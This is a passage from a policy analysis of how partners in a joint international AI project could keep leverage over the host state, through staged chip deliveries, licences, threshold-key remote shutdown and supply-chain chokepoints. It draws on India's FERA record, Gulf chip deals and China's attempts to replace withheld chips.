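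Each partner would also prefer that another bear the cost of cutting off the host. Suppose, with invented figures, that eight partners would each gain 4 if the host gave the project back. One of them, the only maker of an essential machine, could force this alone at a cost of 10 in lost sales. The eight would gain 32 in total, but that partner would lose 6 overall, so it does nothing. If all eight split the cost, each would pay 1.25 and come out 2.75 ahead, but they would have to agree on this quickly while the host offered each of them a separate deal. Where several states make the same item, any of them could also sell the host what the others withheld.

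Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, give a more hopeful account of when cut-offs work. They note that most research on economic sanctions covers states that close their own markets to a target, alone or as an alliance. Scholars have long disagreed about how often this succeeds, and one study that Farrell and Newman cite is titled *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*. They instead study control of the networks that carry money, goods and information, which tend to develop hubs through which most of the traffic passes. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch the traffic, which they call the panopticon effect, or deny others access, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result as a bargaining advantage, which does not guarantee that the state gets what it wants.

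A state can use a chokepoint only if the hub falls under its jurisdiction and its own laws and institutions allow it to order a cut-off. Farrell and Newman find that the United States and its allies together met both conditions for the messaging system that banks use for international payments, "so long as they agree". The United States had jurisdiction over the internet's hubs but no domestic institutions through which it could demand that other countries be shut out.

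For a joint AI project, this makes it crucial which state is the host. If the host were a European or Gulf state, the United States would hold the main chokepoint. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found American-designed chips in every AI project for which it had chip information. Chinese companies had a role in only 6% of the AI projects, and in 0.3% by value. The United States could also use its export controls to stop sales legally. Free-riding is hardly a problem when one state can act alone. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran that also hit foreign firms, although France and other allies protested. But minority partners would have to rely on Washington to act, and it might prefer to make its own bargain with the host.

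If the United States were the host, it would have authority over the chip designers. The remaining chokepoints would lie with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany and Taiwan, which would all have to be willing to stop their companies from selling to their most powerful ally. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding members to make it easier for China to join. The partners would therefore have to persuade Taiwan, which depends on the United States for its defence, to withhold the most important component from outside the group.

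Farrell and Newman describe an older, liberal view of interdependence that also supports the sceptics. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, for example, argued that global networks make states depend on one another, so coercion also hurts the state that uses it. They expected lopsided networks to even out as new links filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman think the imbalances last. The dominance of American-designed chips in AI fits Farrell and Newman's view so far, but it is too recent to settle the matter.

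### How bargains drifted in India

Kobrin's encouraging results for research-heavy manufacturers came mostly from comparing subsidiaries with one another. Vachani (1995), in *Enhancing the Obsolescing Bargain Theory*, instead followed individual manufacturing companies in India over time. The study tested how nine factors affected the share of a subsidiary that the foreign parent owned and the proportion of its ownership that the parent kept. It also measured what the companies received from the government in exchange for giving up shares, which earlier research had not done.

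Vachani concluded that the obsolescing bargain took effect in India over the fifteen years after restrictive legislation. American companies kept a smaller share of their holdings than British and other European ones. Some factors that earlier studies had linked to high ownership mattered less, or had different effects, in explaining how much ownership a company kept. Good terms at the start may therefore be a poor guide to a minority partner's position ten years later. Eden and Molot (2002) say in *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains* that the study gives "some support" to Vernon's theory.

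*Reassessing FERA* (Aldous and Roy 2018) describes how India's Foreign Exchange Regulation Act of 1973 required most companies to reduce foreign ownership to 40%, and 881 companies reported that it might apply to them. Companies that used "sophisticated technology" could ask for an exemption, and possibly a majority did, but mostly this only delayed compliance. Unilever, however, kept 51% of Hindustan Lever, a consumer goods company, after the subsidiary promised to export a tenth of its output and move into high-technology products. Some Indian business groups were waiting to buy the shares that foreigners had to sell, so the law had supporters with a financial interest in it. A host that seized an AI project might likewise have domestic companies waiting to run it.

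IBM's withdrawal from India in the late 1970s is the closest parallel to a cut-off. IBM left after India refused to let it keep full ownership of its subsidiary. Indian companies took its place and, according to *Quest for Self-Sufficiency in Technological Development*, a study of the costs and benefits of the withdrawal, narrowed the technological gap with foreign computer firms. So India did without a leading supplier in a fast-moving industry, and the supplier's departure didn't make the government back down. But the departure also shows that a company will sometimes give up a market rather than accept worse terms. *The Changing Multinational Corporation—A Nation State's Relationships* records that by early 1987 IBM had won several large Indian contracts and was about to return. In *Charting Dynamic Trajectories*, Choudhury and Khanna count both IBM and Coca-Cola as companies that successfully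 left India and re-entered as a strategy.

Defenders of continuing dependence can answer much of this. The technologically advanced companies in Vachani's study kept more of their original terms, and frontier AI is among the most technology-intensive industries. India also made foreign owners sell shares, often to eager buyers, which is much milder than seizing a factory without payment. And the computers of the 1970s were easier to do without than a frontier AI system would be for a government that relied on one for its security. Still, the Indian record suggests that advanced technology slows the host's gains in bargaining power but does not stop them.

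A similar drift could happen in AI. *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* (2025), published in the online law and policy journal Just Security, examines agreements under which the United States would reportedly let the United Arab Emirates buy the equivalent of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with American companies receiving four-fifths of them. One planned site in Abu Dhabi could eventually hold 2.5 million. The analysis treats how leverage shifts over time as a key question. The United States could limit or withdraw export licences if it thought a Gulf state had broken the terms. The Gulf states could freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers, or even try to seize the chips if AI became so strategically important that they felt compelled to control it. The trigger would be a rise in the value of AI, much like the rise in the copper price in Chile.

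The host could have less to lose from a seizure as more chips arrive. If the 2.5 million chips arrived in five equal yearly batches, the host would have 500,000 on its soil after the first year, with 2 million still to come. After the fourth year, it would have 2 million and would give up only the last 500,000 by seizing them. The supplier could keep its leverage by always having another order pending, but only if the host needed the new chips badly enough not to seize the old ones.

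## The case for deliberately maintaining dependence

Supporters of a middle view think that continuing dependence protects minority partners only if the agreement keeps renewing it, so that the host always has another order pending. They want the agreement to specify in advance what the host receives and when, what it must do to receive it, and what stops if it doesn't comply.

### Hostages in ordinary business

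The economist Oliver Williamson explained why both sides of a deal might want such an arrangement. His *Credible Commitments* (1983) distinguishes credible threats from credible commitments. Both usually involve specialised investments that are hard to reverse, but a company makes a threat on its own to get ahead of a rival, while a commitment is a reciprocal act that protects a relationship.

Suppose a supplier must spend $10 million on a machine that only one customer can use. Once the machine exists, the customer can cancel the order or demand a lower price. A court might award compensation, but only after a long dispute over a contract that cannot cover every case. So the customer deposits $10 million, which the supplier keeps if the customer cancels. Williamson calls this kind of pledge a hostage. The supplier is now willing to build the machine, and the customer will cancel only if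 cancelling is worth more to it than $10 million.

In a joint AI project, the partners are in the supplier's position because much of their investment is on the host's territory. The host could offer a hostage by paying for chips in advance. If it had paid for $20 billion worth and received $5 billion worth, it would lose the other $15 billion by seizing the project.

Williamson remarks that a king who loves two daughters equally should pledge the plainer one as a hostage, because the other side will be less tempted to keep her. If the host prepaid billions as security, its partners would be tempted to accuse it of a breach and keep the money. Stopping a data centre would earn them nothing, so they have less reason to do it without cause, but it also wouldn't compensate them for a seizure.

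Dependence also deters seizure only if the partners would really cut off supplies, and they might prefer to settle. The best answer is probably to have supplies stop by default until the partners agree to continue them, so that delay hurts the host. If supplies instead continue until the partners agree to stop them, the host gains from every delay and every separate deal.

### Chips, licences and staff on a timetable

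The simplest device is to deliver chips in batches and make each batch depend on the host's conduct. If the batches are equal, the threat of withholding the next one weakens towards the end, but it stays strong if they grow. If a project received 100,000 chips, then 200,000, then 400,000, the fourth batch would be 800,000, more than the 700,000 already on site. A project that kept up with the frontier would come close to this schedule anyway, since Abecassis and colleagues expect the cost of a leading cluster to almost double each year until 2028. But growth has to stop eventually, and the host would then need only replacements, which would be a fifth of the stock each year if chips last five years.

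Each shipment should depend on conditions the partners can check beforehand, such as whether foreign staff still have access to the site, whether inspectors could count the chips, and whether the host obeyed the last vote that went against it. The partners would argue over a vague condition like "good faith" before every shipment.

The partners could also license software and models for 90 days at a time. In the illustrative model, a host with half of the system's value earns 0.5V this year by cooperating. If the system stopped working when the licence ran out, seizure would bring in only about 0.25V, so even a host that cared only about this year would do better to cooperate. This is the best case for the partners, because it assumes that the system stops completely and that the host wants nothing it could achieve within 90 days. If a ministry delayed a renewal, the research would halt,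 so the partners would probably allow a grace period, which would also give a seizing host more time.

Some of the work could stay outside the host country. *Political Risk as a Hold-Up Problem* (Shotts, 2015) models a company that decides whether to invest and a government that then either expropriates the investment or collects ordinary taxes. The likelihood of expropriation depends partly on whether the government could run the assets itself. Shotts therefore treats hiring and the location of each stage of production, along with lobbying, as protection against seizure.

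A joint AI project might do its large training runs at the host's site while teams in partner countries design the next model, prepare its data and test it. The manufacturers Kobrin studied divided their work similarly, doing nearly all of their research in their home countries. This division has drawbacks, since researchers work better near one another and a project that keeps host staff out of key work loses their skill and some of their goodwill.

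The partners could also send researchers to the host for fixed terms. Suppose 300 foreigners work there on 18-month terms, with departures spread evenly. If the partners stopped sending replacements, half of the foreigners would be gone after nine months without anyone ordering them home. The project would lose productivity every year, because newcomers need months to become useful and would leave soon after they became good at the job.

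### Data centres that need permission to run

Bostrom, whose wider plan is a company with shareholders around the world, suggests a more direct mechanism. M countries each receive a cryptographic key, which they use to periodically send a signed message to the data centres in the host country. The data centres can verify who sent each message, and they keep running only while at least N messages arrive, so stopping them takes M − N + 1 countries withholding their messages.

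In Bostrom's example, any two-thirds of the countries could halt the data centres. With nine partners (M = 9), six would have to withhold their messages to do this, so N would be 4.

Some invented figures can illustrate the trade-off in choosing N. Assume that after a seizure each partner has a 70% chance of withholding its message, independently of the others, and that in an ordinary month each has a 5% chance of failing to send one because of a technical fault, an election or an unrelated quarrel.

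| Messages needed (N) | Partners who must withhold to stop the data centres | Chance of a stop after a seizure | Chance of an unwanted stop in an ordinary month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 73% | About 1 in 870,000 |
| 5 | 5 | 90% | About 1 in 30,000 |
| 7 | 3 | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| 9 | 1 | Almost 100% | 37% |

If every founder had Forethought's kill switch and could use it alone, the results would resemble the last row, with the project stopping every few months for no good reason. Under the two-thirds rule, unwanted stops would almost never happen, but a host would have about a one in four chance of seizing the project and keeping it running. Requiring five messages looks better on these figures.

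The assumption that partners decide independently is doubtful, though, because allies tend to follow one another and a host would court several of them at once. If four of the nine relied on the host for their defence and kept sending their messages, a threshold of four would always be met and would never stop the host. The partners would have to choose N with those states in mind.

Bostrom's scheme is the device on this list most likely to deter a host in a hurry, because a stop takes effect at once. Such a host would also be the least willing to accept it, for the same reason.

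### Chips for the Gulf

The United States has in effect supplied AI chips to the Gulf in stages since 2025, though to national and American companies rather than to a joint project. Plans from May 2025 reportedly included 500,000 chips a year for the United Arab Emirates, a fifth of them for G42, its state-run AI company. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) adds that Humain, the Saudi equivalent, announced 600,000 over three years. The Commerce Department had just rescinded a Biden-era rule that restricted chip sales to many countries, but older rules still required it to approve every sale to these two countries.

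Approvals came slowly. In November 2025 the department authorised the export of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors to G42 and Humain, enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. That was at most about a third of what G42 had wanted for a single year. According to Just Security, the department reportedly acted only after pressing the Emirates to fulfil investment pledges, and it attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Humain received at least some of its chips in December. By July 2026, G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size.

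By then the region was at war. The United States and Israel had begun striking Iran in February, Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in Bahrain and the Emirates, and Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March. Construction became slower and more expensive.

In July the United States largely gave up staging chip exports to the Emirates. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets Emirati government agencies, G42 and its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI import advanced AI chips without a licence. The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027 unless the department gives notice otherwise. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply again.

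This expiry date has produced the clearest sign that staging can change what a recipient does. In September, *Abu Dhabi's G42 Said to Consider a US Controlling Shareholder* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网), reported that G42 was in preliminary talks about taking an American majority owner or setting up a new entity in the United States, but had not made a final decision. Handing control of a national champion to foreigners is a large concession, and the deadline gives G42 a good reason to consider it. But Emirati officials had reportedly already promised the change, so the deadline may only be enforcing an earlier promise.

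The rest of the record gives less support to staging. Just Security blames the delays partly on infighting in the American government. A host that waits for chips because officials in Washington disagree doesn't learn that good conduct brings the next shipment. The easing in July also had little to do with how the Emirates had handled chips. The Commerce Department's export-control agency, in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), justified it by the country's status as a major defence partner and its support in the war. The agency does credit the Emirates with effective export controls in the full rule, but Just Security found no new security commitments and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia.

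The July rule's time limit is oddly placed for a safeguard against seizure. The companies' approval expires, but the approval of the Emirati government's own agencies, including the armed forces, has no end date. If the government ever took over a data centre, its supply would be more secure than the companies'. The United States could still change the rule, but it would have to act, whereas expiring licences would lapse on their own.

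Some control returned in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for exports to any data centre abroad that will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The requirement continues after delivery, so the owner or operator needs a licence if the data centre starts serving such customers later. The bureau also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower standing in the export-control system. A joint project could have similar conditions that continue after delivery. But the bureau's conditions concern Chinese access to computing power, and a host that seized a data centre for its own use would not trigger them.

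The Gulf record shows that staged supply can win money, paperwork and perhaps a change of ownership. It can't show whether staging prevents seizures, because no Gulf government is known to have been about to seize a project.

### Why hosts might refuse, and suppliers might cheat

A host that dislikes depending on its partners will look for other suppliers, and it will look harder the more control those partners have. Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX recently put more money into a data centre near Paris built around the French company Mistral, and Saudi Aramco has invested in a French quantum computing firm. Just Security interprets both investments as a sign of interest in keeping options outside the American and Chinese systems. They diversify the Gulf states' investments but do not provide a second source of advanced chips, which very few companies can make. The main reply to this objection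 is therefore that replacing the partners would take years. Giving the host a larger share would also make it less inclined to look for other suppliers.

It would be harder to persuade governments to accept remote shutdown. A government that used the system for its defence would let foreigners switch it off in a crisis, perhaps at the request of its enemy. The scheme would also give hackers and spies a new target. Bostrom's threshold reduces these risks, because no single country could stop the data centres and the theft of one key would not be enough. The partners could also apply the scheme only to the machines that train new models and exempt those serving hospitals and armies. The host would then keep its present system but be unable to train the next one, so the scheme would deter an impatient government much less.

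If a host refused a switch that only a breach would trigger, its refusal might be some evidence that it did not intend to keep the agreement, since a host that intended to keep it would give up little by accepting. But an honest government might also refuse out of fear of its partners or of hackers, so the evidence would be weak.

Measures to maintain dependence may also be easiest to get from the hosts where partners need them least. A small host with cheap electricity and few researchers might accept nearly any terms, but it already depends on foreigners for most of what the project needs. The United States, which could run a seized project better than any other host, would have the strongest reason to refuse. Partners would need to agree on these measures with a host like the United States before the first data centre opened.

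The third objection is that the supplier may abuse the host's dependence. The American record gives hosts some reason to worry. The Commerce Department linked chips for the Emirates to investment pledges unrelated to the chips' security. In November 2026 the department, citing the risk of diversion, issued a rule requiring licences for advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, effective the day it was published. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that some of the rule's changes were unexpected and that companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A Malaysian company that had planned a data centre on the old terms therefore now needs a licence, while an American competitor in Malaysia can use the exemption.

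Suppliers can also relax their controls for reasons that have nothing to do with the agreement. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, notes that the July rule creates revenue opportunities for American companies. The rule also includes a promise to look favourably on chip exports involving MGX. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that the firm had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency from a company affiliated with the president's family, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that the commerce secretary testify about the rule. Whatever the motives, minority partners that relied on one supplier to maintain pressure would have lost much of their protection in a single day.

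Williamson's emphasis on reciprocity suggests a reply to both problems. The supplier should also have something to lose. It could deposit money that the host would receive if the partners withheld a delivery without cause, as judged by an arbitrator both sides had chosen beforehand. The agreement could also require several partners to approve any cut-off or relaxation of the terms, so that no single government could pressure the host, or excuse it, for its own reasons. These provisions would make the agreement slower to negotiate and harder to run, and a state as powerful as the United States might ignore the arbitrator anyway.

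### What would show that staging works

The number of seizures would be poor evidence of whether staged deliveries deter them, because hosts rarely seize foreign property even without staging. Stronger evidence would be a host that resisted a condition, lost a shipment over it, complied, and then received the chips. The supplier would need to have stated the condition before the dispute, and nothing else important, such as a war, should have changed in the meantime. The Gulf deals meet neither requirement.

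Hosts' behavior after the last delivery would also be informative. If hosts that had received all their chips started to delay inspections or ignore votes, while hosts still waiting for theirs behaved as before, then the pending deliveries had probably been restraining them. If their behavior stayed the same, something else was keeping the agreement together, perhaps trade or a military alliance.

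Where machines need signed messages from partners to keep running, the partners could begin with a rehearsal, withholding enough messages to stop the machines for a few hours on a date the host has accepted. They would repeat this every year. If the host stopped allowing the rehearsals, its partners would have an early warning.

The next test is April 6, 2027, when G42's temporary approval expires. If G42 has an American majority owner by then, the deadline will probably be part of the reason. If G42 remains Emirati and loses its access, other companies with temporary approvals will take their own deadlines more seriously. If it remains Emirati and the Commerce Department renews the approval anyway, those companies will learn that the deadlines are negotiable.

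## How long seized hardware stays useful and whether it can be replaced

A deadline like G42's worries a host only if the chips it already holds lose value without new deliveries. They lose almost none on the day of a seizure, because the machines still run as they did the day before. With readable model weights, the host can keep the system working for its ministries and companies and start a new training run.

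After a cut-off, the host's chips gradually break without spare parts or manufacturer support, while developers elsewhere build bigger clusters. The seized cluster becomes obsolete far more because of these bigger clusters than because of broken chips.

### Breakdowns, spare parts and support

Large clusters break down often. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). The chips in a training run work in step, so a single faulty processor or connection can stop all of them.

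Developers regularly save the state of a run and can restart it from the last copy, so an interruption is not the same as a dead chip. But Meta's figures give a rough ceiling on chip losses. If each of the 419 interruptions had destroyed one chip, the cluster would have lost chips at a rate of about 17% a year. The real loss is presumably much lower, and the example below assumes 5%. Network equipment seems to last longer. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that 0.057% of the links between Alibaba's servers and their switches fail each month, or under 1% a year.

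A host without a supplier could use some of its own machines as spares. Cui (2025) studied two and a half years of errors on Delta, a supercomputer with several types of Nvidia chip, in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*. The paper projected that larger systems would need 5% to 20% extra capacity to cope with failures. Even at the top of that range, a host with no extra machines could set aside a sixth of its chips and train on the rest.

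Support from the manufacturer may be harder to replace than parts. Cui found that the most failure-prone component was a small control processor inside the chip that runs Nvidia's own software. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, and that outsiders do not know how easily other engineers could fix them. The staff of a seized data centre would have an advantage over a smuggler's customers because they would already have experience running the machines.

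Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that operators usually replace chips after three to six years. Operators often replace working chips because newer ones earn more, so a chip may still work after that age. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also cite an estimate that the equipment's yearly depreciation costs about seven times as much as its electricity. A host that had paid nothing for the equipment could therefore run old chips cheaply until they broke. ChinaTalk still counts A100 chips, which Nvidia released in 2020, in China's supply, though it doesn't subtract chips that have burned out.

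### Falling behind the largest clusters

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and found that the computing power of the leading ones doubled every nine months. If a host seized a cluster as large as any in the world, lost 5% of its chips a year and got no replacements, 92.6% of the chips would still work after 18 months (0.95 to the power 1.5). At the doubling rate above, the world's largest cluster would by then have four times as much computing power as before, so the seized one would have about 23% as much as the largest (0.926 divided by 4).

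More recent data suggest a faster fall. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks data centres through satellite images and permits, found that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the seized cluster would be at 16% of the record after 18 months.

| Months after the cut-off | Chips still working | Share of the largest cluster if it doubles every nine months | Share if it doubles every seven months |
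|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 97% | 61% | 54% |
| 12 | 95% | 38% | 29% |
| 18 | 93% | 23% | 16% |
| 24 | 90% | 14% | 8% |
| 36 | 86% | 5% | 2% |

The assumed failure rate hardly affects the result. At the nine-month rate, a cluster that never lost a chip would be at 25% after 18 months, and one that lost 17% of its chips a year would be at 19%.

The growth rate matters more, and it is less certain than the table suggests. The seven-month doubling time comes from only about ten observations, and Epoch AI's list of planned sites implies slower growth. On that list, the record for the largest site rises from 1.1 million *H100-equivalents* (the number of H100 chips with the same peak computing speed) in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028. The seized cluster would then have about 28% of the largest site's computing speed after 18 months. Nine months is a reasonable middle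 figure for the doubling time, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives the same figure for the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter since 2024.

Pilz and colleagues found that more chips and better chips each multiplied computing power by 1.6 a year. If the partners withheld new chip models but the host could buy as many old chips as its rivals bought new ones, it would therefore fall behind more slowly than under a full cut-off. After 18 months it would still have about half the computing power of the largest cluster.

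How much any of this deters a host depends on what it wants the system for. If it wants ordinary work done, such as processing tax returns, and its needs stay the same, the seized chips lose only about 5% of their value a year. In the illustrative model, a patient host with half of the system's value would then seize, because seizing would be worth 6.9V to it and continuing to share 5V, unless the joint system's value were growing by a few per cent a year.

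A host that cares about its position relative to rivals has a much stronger reason to cooperate. At the nine-month rate, its cluster shrinks by 62% relative to the largest in the first year, and a decline of 11% would be enough to deter the same host from seizing it. The cluster's value may not fall in proportion to its relative size, but the result would change only if value depended very little on size. A host that needs the cluster for only six months has less reason to cooperate, because its cluster would still be more than half the size of the largest at the end of that time.

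### Who controls the supply chain

Making an AI chip takes companies in several countries. An American company, most often Nvidia, designs the processor, and TSMC manufactures it on ASML's lithography machines, whose most advanced mirrors come from the German optics company Zeiss. The processor also needs *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of this memory, and the American company Micron makes some. TSMC then packages the processor and memory together.

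The times in this table are rough judgements of how soon a host would notice each kind of cut-off.

| What partners withhold | Who could withhold it | When the host would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips, parts and support | United States | Within weeks or months |
| Manufacture of processors | Taiwan | After several months, once chips already in production have arrived |
| High-bandwidth memory | Mainly South Korea | After any stockpile runs out, perhaps in a year or two |
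| Lithography machines and optics | Netherlands, Germany | After some years, because installed machines keep printing |

China's experience supports the slower estimates. In a 2026 comparison of Nvidia with Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, Epoch AI reports that Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million HBM stacks before American controls on them took effect in December 2024. It expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, which would be up to two years after the controls began. China also can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. Its leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, still produces processors in quantity, but with about half as many transistors per square millimetre as TSMC, and Epoch AI expects that gap to last through 2030. Withholding lithography machines therefore takes effect slowly, but the effect is hard to escape.

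**A United States host.** If the United States seized a project on its soil, the partners could withhold manufacturing, memory, lithography machines and optics, but this would not stop chips already running in Texas. The 23% in the worked example assumes that someone else keeps building larger clusters, but every past and planned record holder on Epoch AI's list is in the United States. Google alone has about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, while the European Union has less than 5%.

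If Taiwan stopped making chips for American companies, the American sites would stop growing, but the partners' sites probably would too, since they run mostly on chips designed in America. The partners could slow the United States, and China might eventually catch up with it, but the partners themselves would have little chance of overtaking the United States soon enough to matter to a host in a hurry.

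The United States could, on its own, cut off finished chips to a Gulf or middle-power host. For example, Epoch AI lists the Stargate site that OpenAI plans to use in the United Arab Emirates at 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 2 million in January 2028, though the war may have made these figures optimistic. If the Emirates seized the site after the first phase and got no more chips, it would start with about 23% of the record and have about 6% by January 2028. If it waited until all the chips had arrived, it would start with 54%.

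A middle power that controls a step in the supply chain would be harder to punish. South Korea could answer a cut-off by withholding memory, and the Netherlands by withholding lithography machines. But they are less likely hosts than the United States or the Emirates. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 40 months to build in South Korea, 24 in the United States and 22 in the Emirates, not counting any delay from the war. By these estimates, the partners would need about two years or more to replace a seized site.

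Partners would have less left to threaten a project in China with, because much of the cut-off is already in place. The project would also start far behind in computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the largest American site, and projects 141,000 in early 2028, about 4% of the largest planned site. Partners might influence China more by offering chips than by withholding them. But Beijing has been pushing its companies towards domestic chips, so the offer is less attractive to the government than to the companies.

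Several likely partners control nothing scarce in this supply chain. Of the nine founders in Forethought's plan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have no company that could stop a data centre from growing by refusing to sell. Britain has Arm, whose designs Nvidia uses in the general-purpose processors that accompany its AI chips, but Nvidia already has those designs and could probably find substitutes. The later investors would contribute only money, which the host would already have received. These states may have researchers to withdraw, but for leverage over hardware they would need the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan to act for them.

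### China as a test of replacement

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. China has spent more time and money than any other country trying to replace withheld AI chips, so its results are probably close to the best that a cut-off host could hope for. But China was never completely cut off. Nvidia designed slower chips to fit each version of the rules, and Chinese companies bought them legally until April 2025.

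ChinaTalk estimated all the computing power that Chinese users can access at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), about an eighth of the world's total. A colleague's separate estimate, which worked backwards from what Chinese models need, gave nearly the same number.

| Source of China's computing power | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 16% |
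| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 32% |
| Chips used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 36% |

After more than three years of controls, about two-thirds of this computing power still came from foreign chips. Even the domestic third relied considerably on foreign suppliers. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, contained processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea.

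#### Domestic output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Together they would equal 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's best chip has about half the computing speed of the H100, which began shipping in 2022.

The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculates that SMIC's most advanced production lines could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if they made nothing else. But of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate, only about 240,000 use HBM made in China. Another 750,000 use slower memory, 430,000 depend mostly on the stockpile of foreign HBM, and 80,000 use smuggled HBM. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

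Production should then grow faster. In an optimistic case for 2030, Epoch AI projects that Huawei will make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, only 12% to 18% of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028. So even a country with a large chip industry would need most of a decade to replace a modest part of the chips it can't buy.

Prices and sales also show a shortage. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that domestic chips could not fully replace Nvidia's H200. In September, *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) put the price of Huawei's new 950DT card above 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. Epoch AI had calculated that Nvidia's B300 gave 3.4 times as much computing speed per dollar as the 950DT, assuming the 950DT cost $20,000. At the new price, the B300 would give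 more than six times as much.

TrendForce, a market research firm, expects domestic products to take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026 (*China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy*, 2026). But this is a share of the chips Chinese buyers can get while the US and Chinese governments both restrict imports, and a host that makes all its own chips can still have very few of them. The forecast therefore doesn't show that China could easily replace seized hardware.

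#### Smuggling and remote access

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's and combines two methods. The first started from indictments and press reports of diverted chips and adjusted for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the volume each one probably sold, which gave about 700,000. The two results are fairly close for an illegal trade.

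Smuggling on that scale could keep a seized data centre in repair but would struggle to keep it near the frontier. A host with 250,000 H100-equivalents that lost 5% a year would need only 12,500 a year as replacements. To keep pace with a frontier that doubles every nine months, it would need another 380,000 in the first year and about 960,000 in the second. Epoch AI estimates that 480,000 were smuggled into China in 2025, so a small host would have to smuggle most of that amount in its first year and twice that amount in its second.

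Renting remote access to chips would help a seizing host even less. Chinese companies rent chips in Southeast Asia largely because the rules have long allowed it, and the new American licence requirement for data centres that serve them may reduce this trade. A host that had just broken a treaty would be asking to rent chips from companies that are in partner countries or need American approval for their next shipment.

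#### Licensed sales

In December 2025 the United States cleared the H200, previously barred by its export controls, for sale to China. It approved about ten buyers. ChinaTechNews' *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) quotes an American export official who told Congress in July that very few chips had arrived. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), China also required import licences, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

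Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). It gave no reason. Chinese companies still wanted a chip that was two generations old, which suggests that domestic supply fell short. But Beijing's own restrictions show that a government may accept worse chips for years to depend less on foreigners. Such a host would be harder to deter than the shortage alone suggests.

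#### Training on domestic chips

A host with enough chips may still be unable to train a frontier model on them. Epoch AI reports that when the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help but still could not get a run to finish. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. The trouble came partly from Huawei's software, which is much less mature than Nvidia's.

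Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a more recent claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If the claim is true, domestic chips can now support very large training runs. Chinese models also trail the best American ones by months rather than years, so a large chip shortage need not produce an equally large gap in model capability.

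### What evidence would settle the point

The most useful missing figure is how quickly a seized data centre deteriorates without its manufacturer's support. Clusters of smuggled Nvidia chips in China already run without that support. Two years of records from one such cluster, covering the share of chips permanently lost and the hours of downtime, would show whether a loss rate of 5% a year is realistic. If the rate were closer to 17%, a host using the chips for ordinary economic purposes would also have a reason to keep the agreement.

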